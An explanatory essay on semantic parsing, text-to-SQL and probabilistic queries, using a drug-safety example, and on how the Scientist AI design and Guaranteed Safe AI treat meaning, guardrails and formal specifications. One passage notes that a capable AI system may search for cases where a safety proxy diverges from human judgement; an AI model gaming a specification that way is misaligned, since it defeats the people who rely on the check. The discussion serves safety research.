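# Semantic parsing and formal query languages as alternatives to free-text questions

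## Background: questions, formal queries and world models

Semantic parsing translates ordinary sentences into a formal language that a computer can evaluate. A question becomes a formal query, which is an expression in logic, SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or a probabilistic programming language. The rules of the language determine what counts as a correct answer. A free-text question instead goes to the answering system in its original words, and the system interprets them, usually without showing the asker how.

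Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, define a formal language by deterministic rules that settle which strings of symbols belong to the language and which objects each string picks out. A string may pick out many objects, but never at random. In English, speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in, which saves a lot of effort but causes misunderstandings when the listener fills in something else. Wagner and colleagues conclude that ordinary language is better for loose requests and a formal language for precise ones. A question about whether a drug has harmed anyone probably needs that precision.

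### A question in logic and in SQL

Suppose a drug-safety officer asks: "Did any patient who took drug A have a serious reaction?" In first-order logic, the textbook notation for statements about things and the relations between them, the question becomes:

∃x∃y Took(x) ∧ Had(x,y) ∧ Serious(y)

The letters x and y are variables, which stand for things in the records without naming them. The sign ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∧ means "and". Took, Had and Serious are predicates, which are names for properties and relations. Took(x) means that x took drug A, Had(x,y) that x had the reaction y, and Serious(y) that y is a serious reaction. The whole line means "there is an x and a y such that x took drug A, x had y, and y is serious". An expression like this, which represents the meaning of a sentence, is called a logical form. It is written as a statement, and the answer to the officer's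 question is yes if the statement is true and no if it is false.

The same question in SQL:

```sql
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT *
  FROM Took
  JOIN Had ON Had.patient = Took.patient
  JOIN Serious ON Serious.reaction = Had.reaction
);
```

FROM gives the starting table. Each JOIN adds another table, and the condition after ON keeps only the pairs of rows that have the same value in a given column. A dot separates a table's name from a column's name, so `Had.patient = Took.patient` has the same role as the repeated x in the logical form. The inner SELECT returns the rows that remain after the joins, and its asterisk means "all columns". EXISTS is true if there is at least one such row and false otherwise.

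Here are some invented records to run it on, from a hospital with four patients. For now, we treat every row as fact; we will use the probabilities later.

| Table | Row | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Took | Ana | 0.9 |
| Took | Ben | 0.8 |
| Took | Carla | 0.5 |
| Had | Ana, rash | 0.9 |
| Had | Ben, seizure | 0.5 |
| Had | Dev, seizure | 0.7 |
| Serious | seizure | 0.9 |

The denotation of a formal query is the answer it yields on a given database, and we can work it out from the query's parts. Serious(y) picks out one reaction, seizure. Adding Had(x,y) gives two pairs, Ben with a seizure and Dev with a seizure. Adding Took(x) removes Dev, who never took drug A. One pair remains, so the two ∃ signs yield "true". Without the first ∃, the denotation would be the set of patients who meet the conditions, which here contains only Ben.

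If a clerk deletes the row for Ben's seizure, the query's denotation changes to "false", but its meaning does not. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, makes the separation between understanding a sentence and executing the result against a body of facts central to the field. His example is "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which a person can understand without working out that the answer is 7.

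A semantic parser does the first job. When its output is SQL, researchers call the task text-to-SQL. Large language models now do most of this translating. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task's input as a question together with a schema, which is the list of tables and columns that a query may use. In the example, the schema lists Took, Had and Serious with their columns, but no patients. The schema also limits what anyone can ask. The hospital's tables have no column for dates, so no query over them can check whether a seizure came before or after the dose.

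A sentence may translate into several formal queries, and each one that a parser considers is a candidate parse. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a request for wellness programs and day spas that cost $150. The query returns two places if the price applies to both types, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. Both queries are valid SQL, and nothing in the database shows which one was intended.

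Even a correct reading of a sentence may miss what the person wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. His example is an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Most programmers would return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted every repeated number removed would expect 1, 3, 4. The officer's query also has an intent gap, because it is true even if Ben had his seizure a year before he first took drug A, and she presumably did not mean to count that case.

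### Montague's claim and the moon rocks

The idea that English sentences have logical forms was once contested. The logician Richard Montague opened his paper *Universal grammar* (1970) by declaring that he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages, such as English, and the notations that logicians invent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics*, he meant that one mathematical theory can cover the syntax and semantics of both, even though natural languages develop without rules laid down in advance. He worked the theory out for a deliberately small fragment of English and conceded that nobody yet had an adequate semantics for the whole language. Semantic parsing follows this tradition in building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, as in the calculation about Ben.

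Around the same time, William Woods was building working systems that expressed truth conditions, a notion he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, as procedures a machine could run. His best-known system is LUNAR, which he describes in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978). NASA wanted geologists to be able to ask questions about its chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 rocks without learning a programming language or the conventions of the database, which listed aluminium, for instance, under the formula of its oxide. LUNAR translated typed English into a notation close to logic and ran the result on a table of 13,000 entries. A question about whether sample S10046 contains olivine became (TEST (CONTAIN S10046 OLIV)), and the system printed yes or no.

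At a demonstration in 1971, a preliminary version of the system answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and the remaining 10% because of real failures of parsing or interpretation. These are good figures for 1971, but Woods counted only questions about what the database contained and excluded comparatives, which the system could not yet handle. According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, the geologists asked 111 questions, and the system had much more trouble with people who were not geologists. It may therefore have succeeded partly because its users already knew how to phrase their questions.

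### Uncertain facts and unrecorded ones

LUNAR treated its table as true. Hospital records are less reliable. Ben may have collected drug A and never swallowed it, and his "seizure" may have been a faint. A probabilistic database represents this uncertainty by attaching a probability to each row, as in the last column of the table above.

The meaning of the query does not change, but its answer is now a number. Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019), in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, set out the standard definition. Each way of keeping some rows and dropping the others is a possible world. If the rows are independent of one another, the probability of a world is the product of p for every row it keeps and 1 − p for every row it drops. The probability of a yes/no query Q is then the sum over the worlds in which Q is true:

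P(Q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which Q is true

Each of the seven rows can be present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible worlds. The officer's query is true in the 16 worlds that contain all three rows it depends on (Ben took the drug, Ben had a seizure, seizures are serious), and the probabilities of those worlds add up to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the rows are independent. If a bad batch of drug A caused one seizure, a second becomes more likely, and a database this simple cannot represent that connection.

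Carla contributes nothing to the 0.36. She may well have taken the drug, but no row links her to a reaction. The usual rule gives a missing row probability zero, which is a stronger claim than anyone at the hospital would make.

A world model, meaning any representation of how the world is and works from which a system computes the probability of statements, can do better here because it also covers facts that nobody recorded. Suppose a model trained on many earlier patients gives a probability of 0.2 that Carla had a seizure, and everything else stays the same. The probability that Ben had both the drug and a seizure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for Carla it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that at least one of them had both is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and multiplying by the 0.9 probability that seizures are serious gives 0.414. The officer's answer rises from 36% to about 41% because the model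 accounts for a possible seizure that isn't in the records, so the new answer is only as good as the model's estimate for Carla.

Working systems get such probabilities in different ways. *GenSQL* (Huot, Ghavami and colleagues, 2024) adds a few constructs to SQL, including PROBABILITY OF an event UNDER a model. In one example, the table comes from a group of local hospitals and the model from a national patient database, so the probabilities draw on people whom the local table does not list. *Semantic Parsing to Probabilistic Programs for Situated Question Answering* (Krishnamurthy, Tafjord and Kembhavi, 2016) answers questions about school diagrams of food webs instead of a table. It turns "How many organisms eat deer?" into a formal query that counts every x that eats deer, and a trained model estimates from the arrows in the diagram which animals eat which. Both systems use formal queries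 and get their probabilities from a model. The Scientist AI proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) would instead estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

### From an intention to an answer

Between what the officer wants to know and the number on her screen lie six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

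1. Wording. She puts what she wants to know into a sentence, and may leave out a condition she takes for granted, such as that the reaction came after the dose.
2. Translation. The parser turns the sentence into a query, and may choose the wrong candidate parse or drop the join between Took and Had, so that Dev's seizure counts against a drug he never took.
3. Vocabulary. The parser matches her words to names in the schema, and "serious" may end up on a column for how intense a reaction felt when she meant how dangerous it was.
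4. Available facts. The database or world model supplies what it has, and a seizure may be missing from it or carry a bad probability.
5. Computation. The system works out the answer, and with thousands of patients an exact probability may take too long. *Probabilistic Databases with MarkoViews* (2012) gives a query of exactly this shape as its example of one that is hard in general.
6. Reading the answer. She sees "true" or 0.41, and may conclude that drug A caused the harm, which the query never tested.

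What goes missing at the first step tends to stay missing. Wagner and colleagues express this with a standard result of information theory. Let Y be the query the officer would have written had she been fluent in SQL, T the task as she conceives it, U her sentence and Ŷ the query that the parser produces from it. Then

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;U) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y at the outset, and I(Y;U) is the amount by which knowing U reduces it. So a parser that works from the sentence alone cannot produce a query that is closer to her intention, in this sense, than the sentence was. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) gives the request to "find elderly people" as an example. The SQL for it has to contain an age, the person never mentioned one, and a parser that writes 65 has made the number up. The officer can close the gap by answering a question from the system or by correcting the query,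 because either way she adds information. She could also write the SQL herself and skip the sentence.

Matching the words of a question to a database is harder than an outsider might expect. One test question examined in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) is about "Fresno schools", but Fresno is both a city and a county, and the database has a column for each. The problem is far worse in real drug-safety databases. In *Automating Pharmacovigilance Evidence Generation*, Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) tried to query the one at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which has more than 500 tables. They gave GPT-4, a leading model of the time, 60 questions from old user logs and a 290-page description of the schema, and a safety-data expert passed 5 of the 60 queries. When they added a plain-language document by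 the company's own experts, 47 passed. When they cut the schema description to 29 pages without adding the document, only 6 passed, so the explanations in the document seem to have mattered much more than the length of the schema description. One explanation concerned follow-up letters, which have no entry of their own in the database and are stored among the case attachments, under a classification that contains the words "FU Attempt".

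The pass rates come from a 2024 study of a model that was then a year old. Today's agents can look through a database before writing a query, so they would probably discover some of this on their own. They would still have to guess at unwritten rules that only the staff know.

An error in one step can also cause an error in a later one. In the error analysis of *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025), some queries used the wrong tables or columns because the model had already misunderstood what the user wanted. In one case, the question was about the "frequency" of a text. The model counted how often the text occurred in a file, while the reference answer counted the distinct pairs of repository and programming language in which it appeared.

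## Free-text questions in the Scientist AI design, and the case for formal ones

The Scientist AI would take the officer's question in English and return a probability, without translating the question into SQL. Bengio and colleagues want a system that predicts the world well but has no goals of its own. Its core is a neural network, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is still building the system, and the 2026 paper describes some steps only as requirements for a future algorithm, so most of what follows is about how the system should behave.

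### Queries made of sentences

The basic unit is a valid statement, a sentence about the world that is definitely true or definitely false. Each valid statement names a variable equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For example, a prediction of rain in Montreal on a given date is valid, and so is "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", but "Red is the best color" and "Hello!" are not.

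Adding context in this way can change the question. "Ben's reaction was serious" may be too vague to be true or false. "The hospital classed Ben's reaction as serious" is either true or false, but it is about the hospital's records rather than the reaction itself.

Users can join statements with ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). These two signs are enough to express "or" as well, since "A or B" is the same as ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). A query is a pair (x, y), where x is the context and y is what the user wants to know. The Predictor returns Q(y | x), which is its estimate of

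Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the training data, a set of n records. P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution that the designers fix before looking at the data and that favours simple explanations. Pₙ is the posterior, the prior updated on Dₙ.

For the officer, x might be "Ben took drug A" and y "Ben had a seizure within a week of his first dose", with enough detail to identify Ben. The officer can't ask this in SQL because the hospital's tables have no dates, but the Predictor could still give a probability based on whatever it had learned about drug A, seizures and patients like Ben.

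The Scientist AI's question format is already a small formal language with English sentences inside it. The signs ¬ and ∧ have fixed meanings, but there is no ∃, so the grammar treats "at least one patient who took drug A had a serious reaction" as a single unit. In first-order logic, that statement follows from three facts: Ben took drug A, Ben had a seizure, and seizures are serious. The Scientist AI's grammar does not connect the statement to these facts, so the Predictor has to learn the connection from data.

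The officer also has to ask about what happened, rather than what someone wrote about it. Most training data is text that people wrote, and people lie and make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues would therefore store most of it as communication acts, such as "a nurse wrote on 3 May that Ben had a seizure". They reserve factual syntax, the bare "Ben had a seizure", for things like measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. It may be almost certain that the nurse wrote this but only about 50% likely that Ben had a seizure. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, suggest letting public users ask questions only in this "fact mode".

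### Where the meaning comes from

In many statistical models, a variable gets its meaning from examples. If doctors label a thousand brain recordings as "seizure" or "no seizure", the variable means whatever the doctors were labelling. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, Bengio (2025) explains that the Scientist AI cannot rely on such examples. It has a variable for every property that a short text can describe, and most of them will never appear in the data as known facts, so the text that names each variable has to supply its meaning.

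Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the ordinary meaning of sentences through semantic anchoring, the idea that a statement gets its meaning from all the observations it helps to explain. When a record contains someone's claim that X, the system must consider X itself as part of the explanation. The nurse's note thus forces it to put a probability on "Ben had a seizure". That probability has to fit with Ben's brain recording, a discharge letter in French and his brother's claim that he only fainted. If the system took the sentence to mean any sudden collapse, it would expect the wrong brain recordings and need extra exceptions to explain the ones it saw. Training favours compact explanations, so the system should learn the ordinary meaning instead.

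This is fairly convincing for "seizure" but less so for "serious", which can describe either dangerous reactions or intense ones. Each use fits the texts in which it occurs. With more data, the Predictor can learn that the word has two uses, but not which one the officer has in mind.

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to have semantic coverage, which means it must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data prove that reading wrong. It does not have to guess which reading was intended, and any ambiguity that remains should show up as uncertainty in the answer. This is sensible, but it makes the answer harder to use. If the officer gets 0.4, she cannot tell from the number whether the uncertainty is about Ben having had a seizure or about what she meant by "serious". The system can return the intermediate statements it relied on, which may help her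 find out.

Whether a trained Predictor would have semantic coverage is an open question. Bengio and colleagues assume that it would, given enough data and computation, for the kinds of statement that matter (Assumption 4.11, adequate natural language semantics). They argue informally that language models already understand text well and that a good Predictor should inherit that ability. They concede that skill with language does not guarantee that a factual statement refers to the right thing, and they rely on semantic anchoring to address this. For sentences the system has never seen, they rely on the fact that people build new sentences from familiar parts.

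They also propose to test the assumption with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For Ben, such pairs might look like this:

| First statement | Second statement | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ben had a seizure | A nurse wrote that Ben had a seizure | The probabilities may differ |
| Ben had a seizure | Ben suffered a seizure | The probabilities are equal |
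| Ben had a seizure | Ben did not have a seizure | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Ben had a seizure | Ben had two seizures | The second is no more probable than the first |

A Predictor can pass these tests and still have the wrong meaning. If "serious" stood for "intense" everywhere in the system, paraphrases would still agree, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation would still add up to 1. Detecting a consistent misreading requires an outside standard. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said that he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but could not rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings against those of a normal language model. That would probably catch gross errors, but it would rely on one system's learned understanding of English to check another's.

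### If the assumption is false

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if it approaches the posterior, covers the intended meaning of the statements in its queries, and avoids unwarranted confidence. Without this semantic coverage, their argument for accuracy fails. The officer might get an excellent estimate of the probability that somebody had an intense reaction and mistake it for the probability of a dangerous one.

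The design includes a safety guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of some harmful event by more than a set amount. The designers can describe that event in English. If the Predictor has semantic coverage, a reading of "harm" under which the answer is dangerous raises the estimate, and the guardrail withholds the answer. Without semantic coverage, the Predictor may have ruled out that reading, in which case the guardrail lets the answer through.

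One of the paper's safety arguments is that, with enough computation, the guardrail becomes as good as one that used the posterior itself. This argument depends on accuracy, so it loses its support too. The main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail. Its proof does not use the assumption about meaning, only the condition that training does not greatly raise the share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar level of error. But the theorem applies to whatever event the "harm" variable actually tracks, so it is much less useful if the designers had a different event in mind. Bengio and colleagues write that their safety guarantees rely on the Predictor having enough data to learn what statements mean.

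Bengio and colleagues reply that isolated misreadings are not very dangerous, because a disaster would require many errors that all supported the same harmful plan, which they expect to be extremely rare. That seems right for errors scattered at random over thousands of unrelated sentences. The argument is weaker for a word like "harm", which may occur in every safety query, because a single misunderstanding could then skew them all the same way. They accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous. They expect it to conflict with what the system knows about paraphrases and contradictions, though a consistent misreading might not.

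### Room for formal statements

In an earlier version of the design, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), theories and queries would be logical statements in either natural language or a formal language. Bengio and colleagues chose logical statements because the probability of an event differs from the probability of a string of words. A language model divides its probability among "Ben had a seizure", "Ben suffered a seizure" and every other way to continue the text, so none of these numbers is the probability that he had one. In the short term, they planned to train a model to turn a text into a probability distribution over sequences of logical statements, each in natural language. This is close to semantic parsing, except that the target language is a tidier kind of English.

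The 2025 design also handles ambiguous safety rules cautiously. The system collects the plausible interpretations of a rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. It can therefore block an action that is dangerous under only one interpretation, if that interpretation is plausible enough.

This makes sense for a guardrail, because blocking a harmless action is usually less bad than allowing a catastrophe. The officer has no equally safe option, because patients may lose a useful drug if she overstates the risk and may go on taking a harmful one if she understates it. So she needs to decide what she meant by "serious".

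The 2026 version still allows statements in mathematics and code. "This SQL query returns true on the hospital's records of 1 June" should be a valid statement under its definitions, because it is definitely true or false. A user could therefore ask the Scientist AI a formal query and use English for everything that SQL cannot express.

### What a formal query adds

The rules of logic and the definitions of its three predicates give the officer's logical form one meaning in advance. Two hospitals that use this form with the same definitions are asking the same question. The Scientist AI would learn the meaning of her English sentence from data, so retraining it on a larger dataset could change the question slightly without anyone noticing.

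She or a colleague can also read the formal query and see that it has no condition on dates. With a free-text question, they can read only her own sentence, which also lacks the condition. The Scientist AI's explanations might expose the problem, but Bengio and colleagues admit that a neural network could hold beliefs that are never expressed in words.

Formal queries also stay consistent when they are combined. The probability of a formal query over a probabilistic database is a sum over the possible worlds in which it is true, so the probabilities of a query and its negation always add up to 1. "Ben took drug A and had a seizure" can never be more probable than "Ben had a seizure". The ideal posterior also has these properties, but Bengio and colleagues expect that the actual Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent probability distribution. Training would penalise inconsistencies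 without removing them all. Small errors hardly matter for a single question, but they can add up when a user combines dozens of answers.

The most ambitious argument for formal queries is that they make proof possible. A proof needs an exact statement of what it is supposed to prove. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper of which Bengio is also a co-author, propose to build AI safety on such statements. Their framework has three components:

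- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. At best this is a proof, and otherwise it may be an upper limit on the probability of failure.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. For each sequence, the system has to verify that the risk of a harmful application is below a conservative limit. The specification is in effect a formal query to the world model, and the laboratory may go ahead only if the sequence passes this yes-or-no test.

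Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked, from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want). Level 2 is a specification in natural language that a black-box AI interprets. An English description of harm for the Scientist AI's guardrail would probably fall near Level 2. Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties are at Level 3, and those of comprehensive properties are at Level 6.

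Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. At Level 9, the true probability of failure is guaranteed not to exceed the verifier's figure if the world model is right. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people do not have to follow it themselves. Regulators and rival companies could agree on a specification in public and then check the proof without trusting the developer. This is an advantage over a probability from a neural network, which outsiders would have to take largely on trust.

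The phrase "as long as the world model is right" carries a lot of weight, though. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose that a proof covers n steps into the future, and that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 0.1% probability of error, the probability of no error in 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even with a flawless proof, the guarantee for the real world would be weak.

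They answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair answer, and it also applies to the officer. Her figure of 0.36 depends on the assumption that the database rows were independent, which anyone can see and dispute.

### What logic leaves open

Formal queries can express much less than English can. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with specifications, which become harder to write as an AI system's tasks become more open-ended. They consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues were more pessimistic. They thought it seemed impossible to formally define the difference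 between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case.

A common solution is to replace a vague word with a proxy that is easier to measure. The officer might count a reaction as serious if the patient stayed in hospital overnight. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match our judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once someone optimises for the proxy, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the drug's licence depended on the officer's count, its maker would have a reason to promote treatment at home. This is a serious objection to proxies in safety specifications, since a capable AI system may search for cases where the proxy and our judgement differ. It matters less for a question that someone asks once, to find something out.

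Logic also doesn't determine what its symbols refer to in the world. Serious(seizure) is true in the hospital's database because somebody entered that row. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to define "toxic", because whether a molecule poisons people also depends on facts about human cells. Their Level 4 combines a logical formula with neural networks that have learned which real situations count as instances of a concept. The formula is exact, but each network may have learned the wrong concept, just as the Predictor may misinterpret a sentence. When people define the predicates instead, they usually use ordinary words.

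A formal query still contains ambiguous language, but only in a few predicates. The officer and her colleagues can work out the definition of Serious once and reuse it in every query that needs it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases on which two candidate specifications give different results. If the AI showed her a patient with an agonising but harmless rash, the officer would know at once whether she wanted to count it as Serious.

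Someone still has to write the query. If a parser translates the officer's sentence and keeps only one candidate parse, it rules out every other reading, which violates semantic coverage. When the parser picks the wrong reading, a good free-text Predictor would do better, because the reading she intended would still influence the answer. But if the officer can read SQL, she can catch the parser's mistake before she runs the query, whereas she has no comparable way to check how a neural network interpreted her sentence.

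## How a semantic parser turns a question into a query

If the officer can't write SQL, a semantic parser has to write the query for her. Most parsers today use a language model, which makes it hard to see how a word becomes a piece of a query. Older parsers used a grammar to build the query word by word, so they are a better place to start.

### From words to a logical form

A grammar-based parser has a lexicon, which pairs each word with a grammatical type and a fragment of logic, and a few rules for combining neighbouring phrases. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, worked with questions about US geography, which are simpler than the officer's. "What states border Texas?" should become

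λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)

The sign λ (lambda) marks a gap in an expression, here called x. The expression stands for everything that makes the condition true when it fills the gap, so this one picks out the states that border Texas. The parser needs four lexicon entries to build it:

| Word | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| what | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf.λg.λx. f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| states | N | λx. state(x) |
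| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy. borders(y, x) |
| Texas | NP | texas |

S is a sentence, N a noun and NP a noun phrase. The slashes show what is missing. A phrase of type A/B becomes an A when it gets a B on its right, and a phrase of type A\B becomes an A when it gets a B on its left. So "border" needs a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left. Each time two phrases combine, the meaning of one fills a gap in the meaning of the other:

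1. "border" takes "Texas" and becomes λy. borders(y, texas), the property of bordering Texas.
2. "what" takes "states" and becomes λg.λx. state(x) ∧ g(x), which still lacks a second property, g.
3. "what states" takes "border Texas" as that property, and the result is the logical form above.

The officer's question would need more entries, including one for "who", but the parser would combine them in the same way.

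### Scoring the candidates

Many words have more than one entry. "New York" may be a city or a state, and "serious" may mean dangerous or intense. Each choice can lead to a different candidate parse, so the parser needs a way to rank them. The usual choice before neural networks took over was a log-linear model, which Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, write in essentially this form:

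p(z | x) = exp(φ(x, z) · θ) / Σ exp(φ(x, z′) · θ), summed over all z′ in C(x)

- x is the question, and z is one candidate logical form for it.
- C(x) is the set of all candidates the parser considers for x.
- φ(x, z) is a list of counts, called features. One feature might count how often the parser used the entry on which "New York" is a city.
- θ is a list of weights, one per feature, which the parser learns in training. A high weight means that the feature is usually a good sign.
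- The dot multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results, which gives z a score.
- The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

Liang works this out for his question about the largest prime less than 10. His grammar contains a sensible rule in which "largest" means the maximum and a nonsense rule in which it means the minimum, so there are two candidates, with the answers 7 and 2. If the sensible rule has a weight of 1, the nonsense rule −1 and every other rule 0, the correct candidate has a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or about 0.88, and the other has a probability of about 0.12.

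The probabilities that the parser assigns to candidate queries are only relative to one another. If the grammar cannot produce the right query, the wrong ones still have probabilities that add up to 1.

### Training on queries and training on answers

The early learning systems needed examples of questions paired with the correct logical forms. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's CHILL (1996) learned from such pairs which parsing step to take next, but people still had to supply a lexicon of word meanings.

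Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser learned most of the lexicon too. Given the sentence "Utah borders Idaho" and the logical form borders(utah, idaho), their program pairs every run of words in the sentence with every fragment it can cut from the logical form. This produces the right entry for "borders" and many wrong ones, such as one in which "borders" means Idaho. The program then parses each training sentence, keeps only the entries that occur in the best-scoring parse with the correct logical form, adjusts the weights and repeats. On the geography questions, this pruning cut the number of new entries from about 394 per training sentence to about 5.

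The resulting parser was brittle. It could not handle "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because no entry allowed "run" to combine with "through" at the front of the sentence. In such cases it returned nothing, which is a fairly safe way to fail, since the user at least knows she has no answer. When it did return a logical form for a test question about geography, that form was right 96% of the time.

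Writing logical forms is slow work for people who know the notation. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a parser on questions and answers alone, so that an annotator only had to know which states border Texas. If y is the correct answer, training tries to raise

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z in C(x) whose denotation is y

All the weights start at zero, so the parser has almost nothing to guide its search at first. It keeps at most 100 candidates for each stretch of the sentence, and only about 30% of the training questions end up with a candidate that gives the right answer. The parser learns from those questions, skips the rest and searches again with better weights. After a few rounds, the share rises to about 97%. With one hand-picked example word for each predicate, such as "long" for length, this parser answered slightly more of the geography questions correctly than the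 best parsers trained on logical forms.

### Right answers from wrong queries

Suppose the officer's question is a training example, with the answer "yes". A query that drops the join between Took and Had also returns "true", so training rewards it. Yes/no questions are especially prone to this problem, because any query that returns "true" counts as a success.

In Liang's example of such a case, four candidates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two return the right answer. The training rule then pushes the probabilities towards 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the candidate at 0.1 is a wrong query that returns the right answer by chance, the rule still pushes it towards twice its original probability.

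Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, call these lucky queries spurious. One of their examples is about an athlete's results:

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

The answer to the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is Thailand. A correct query takes the rows with a first place and returns the venue of the last one. Two spurious queries also return Thailand. One returns the venue of the first place with the longest time. The other subtracts 1 from the year in the bottom row to get 2007 and looks up where the athlete competed that year. With Pasupat and Liang's grammar, about 25,000 logical forms per question gave the right answer on average. In a sample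 they annotated by hand, only about 3,000 per question were equivalent to the correct one.

To remedy this, they shuffled the table's cells and asked people the same question again. In one shuffled table, the correct query returns China, but the query about the longest time returns Germany. Crowd workers' answers on five shuffled tables per question eliminated 92% of the spurious logical forms. For 11% of the questions, though, the answers eliminated every candidate, partly because workers made mistakes and partly because some shuffled tables made no sense, for example by listing people's deaths before their births.

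Liang and colleagues had a similar problem with a database of job advertisements. Nearly half of the correct queries returned no jobs, so a wrong query that also returned none would often have looked right. They replaced the database with a random one, in which each of 100 jobs had each possible property with a probability of 0.8. In this database, two queries about different properties return the same jobs with a probability of (0.8² + 0.2²)¹⁰⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. Some of the random jobs had several employers at once, but that doesn't matter for training.

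They did not do this for the geography questions, where the parser learned that "sparse" refers to elevation. Alaska is the most sparsely populated state and also has the highest elevation, so the wrong meaning gave the right answer.

Language models can learn in much the same way. Snowflake, a data company, trained its Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 models with simple rewards based on execution accuracy, meaning whether a query returns the same result as a human-written reference query. A wrong query that happens to return the right result gets the same reward as a correct one, though such matches are probably rarer in large databases.

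### What language models changed

According to *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023), the leading text-to-SQL models since 2016 have treated the task as translation from one sequence to another. The network takes the question and the schema as input and generates the query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question, the schema and the tokens before it.

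A big advantage of using a neural network is that it doesn't need a lexicon. People asked questions like "how long did Ian Armstrong serve?", where the query has to subtract one year from another although no word in the question means "subtract". A network can learn such patterns from examples without anyone writing an entry for them.

But a network that writes whatever token seems likely can also write a query that doesn't run. In 2021, this happened with 12% of the queries from a version of T5, a language model from Google, that Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, had trained on text-to-SQL. Their solution, PICARD, is a form of constrained decoding: a program checks the query while the model is still writing it. At each step it takes the few most probable next tokens and tests whether each could continue a valid query. A token that fails gets a score of minus infinity, so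 the model cannot choose it. There are three levels of checking:

- The lowest level checks spelling and names. When T5 wrote `cell_phone` for a column whose name was `cell_number`, this was enough to block the mistake.
- The next level checks grammar, such as the order of the clauses.
- The highest level also checks that the tables in the query contain the columns it uses. For "What are the makers and models?", T5 chose a table called `car_makers`, but only `model_list` had both columns.

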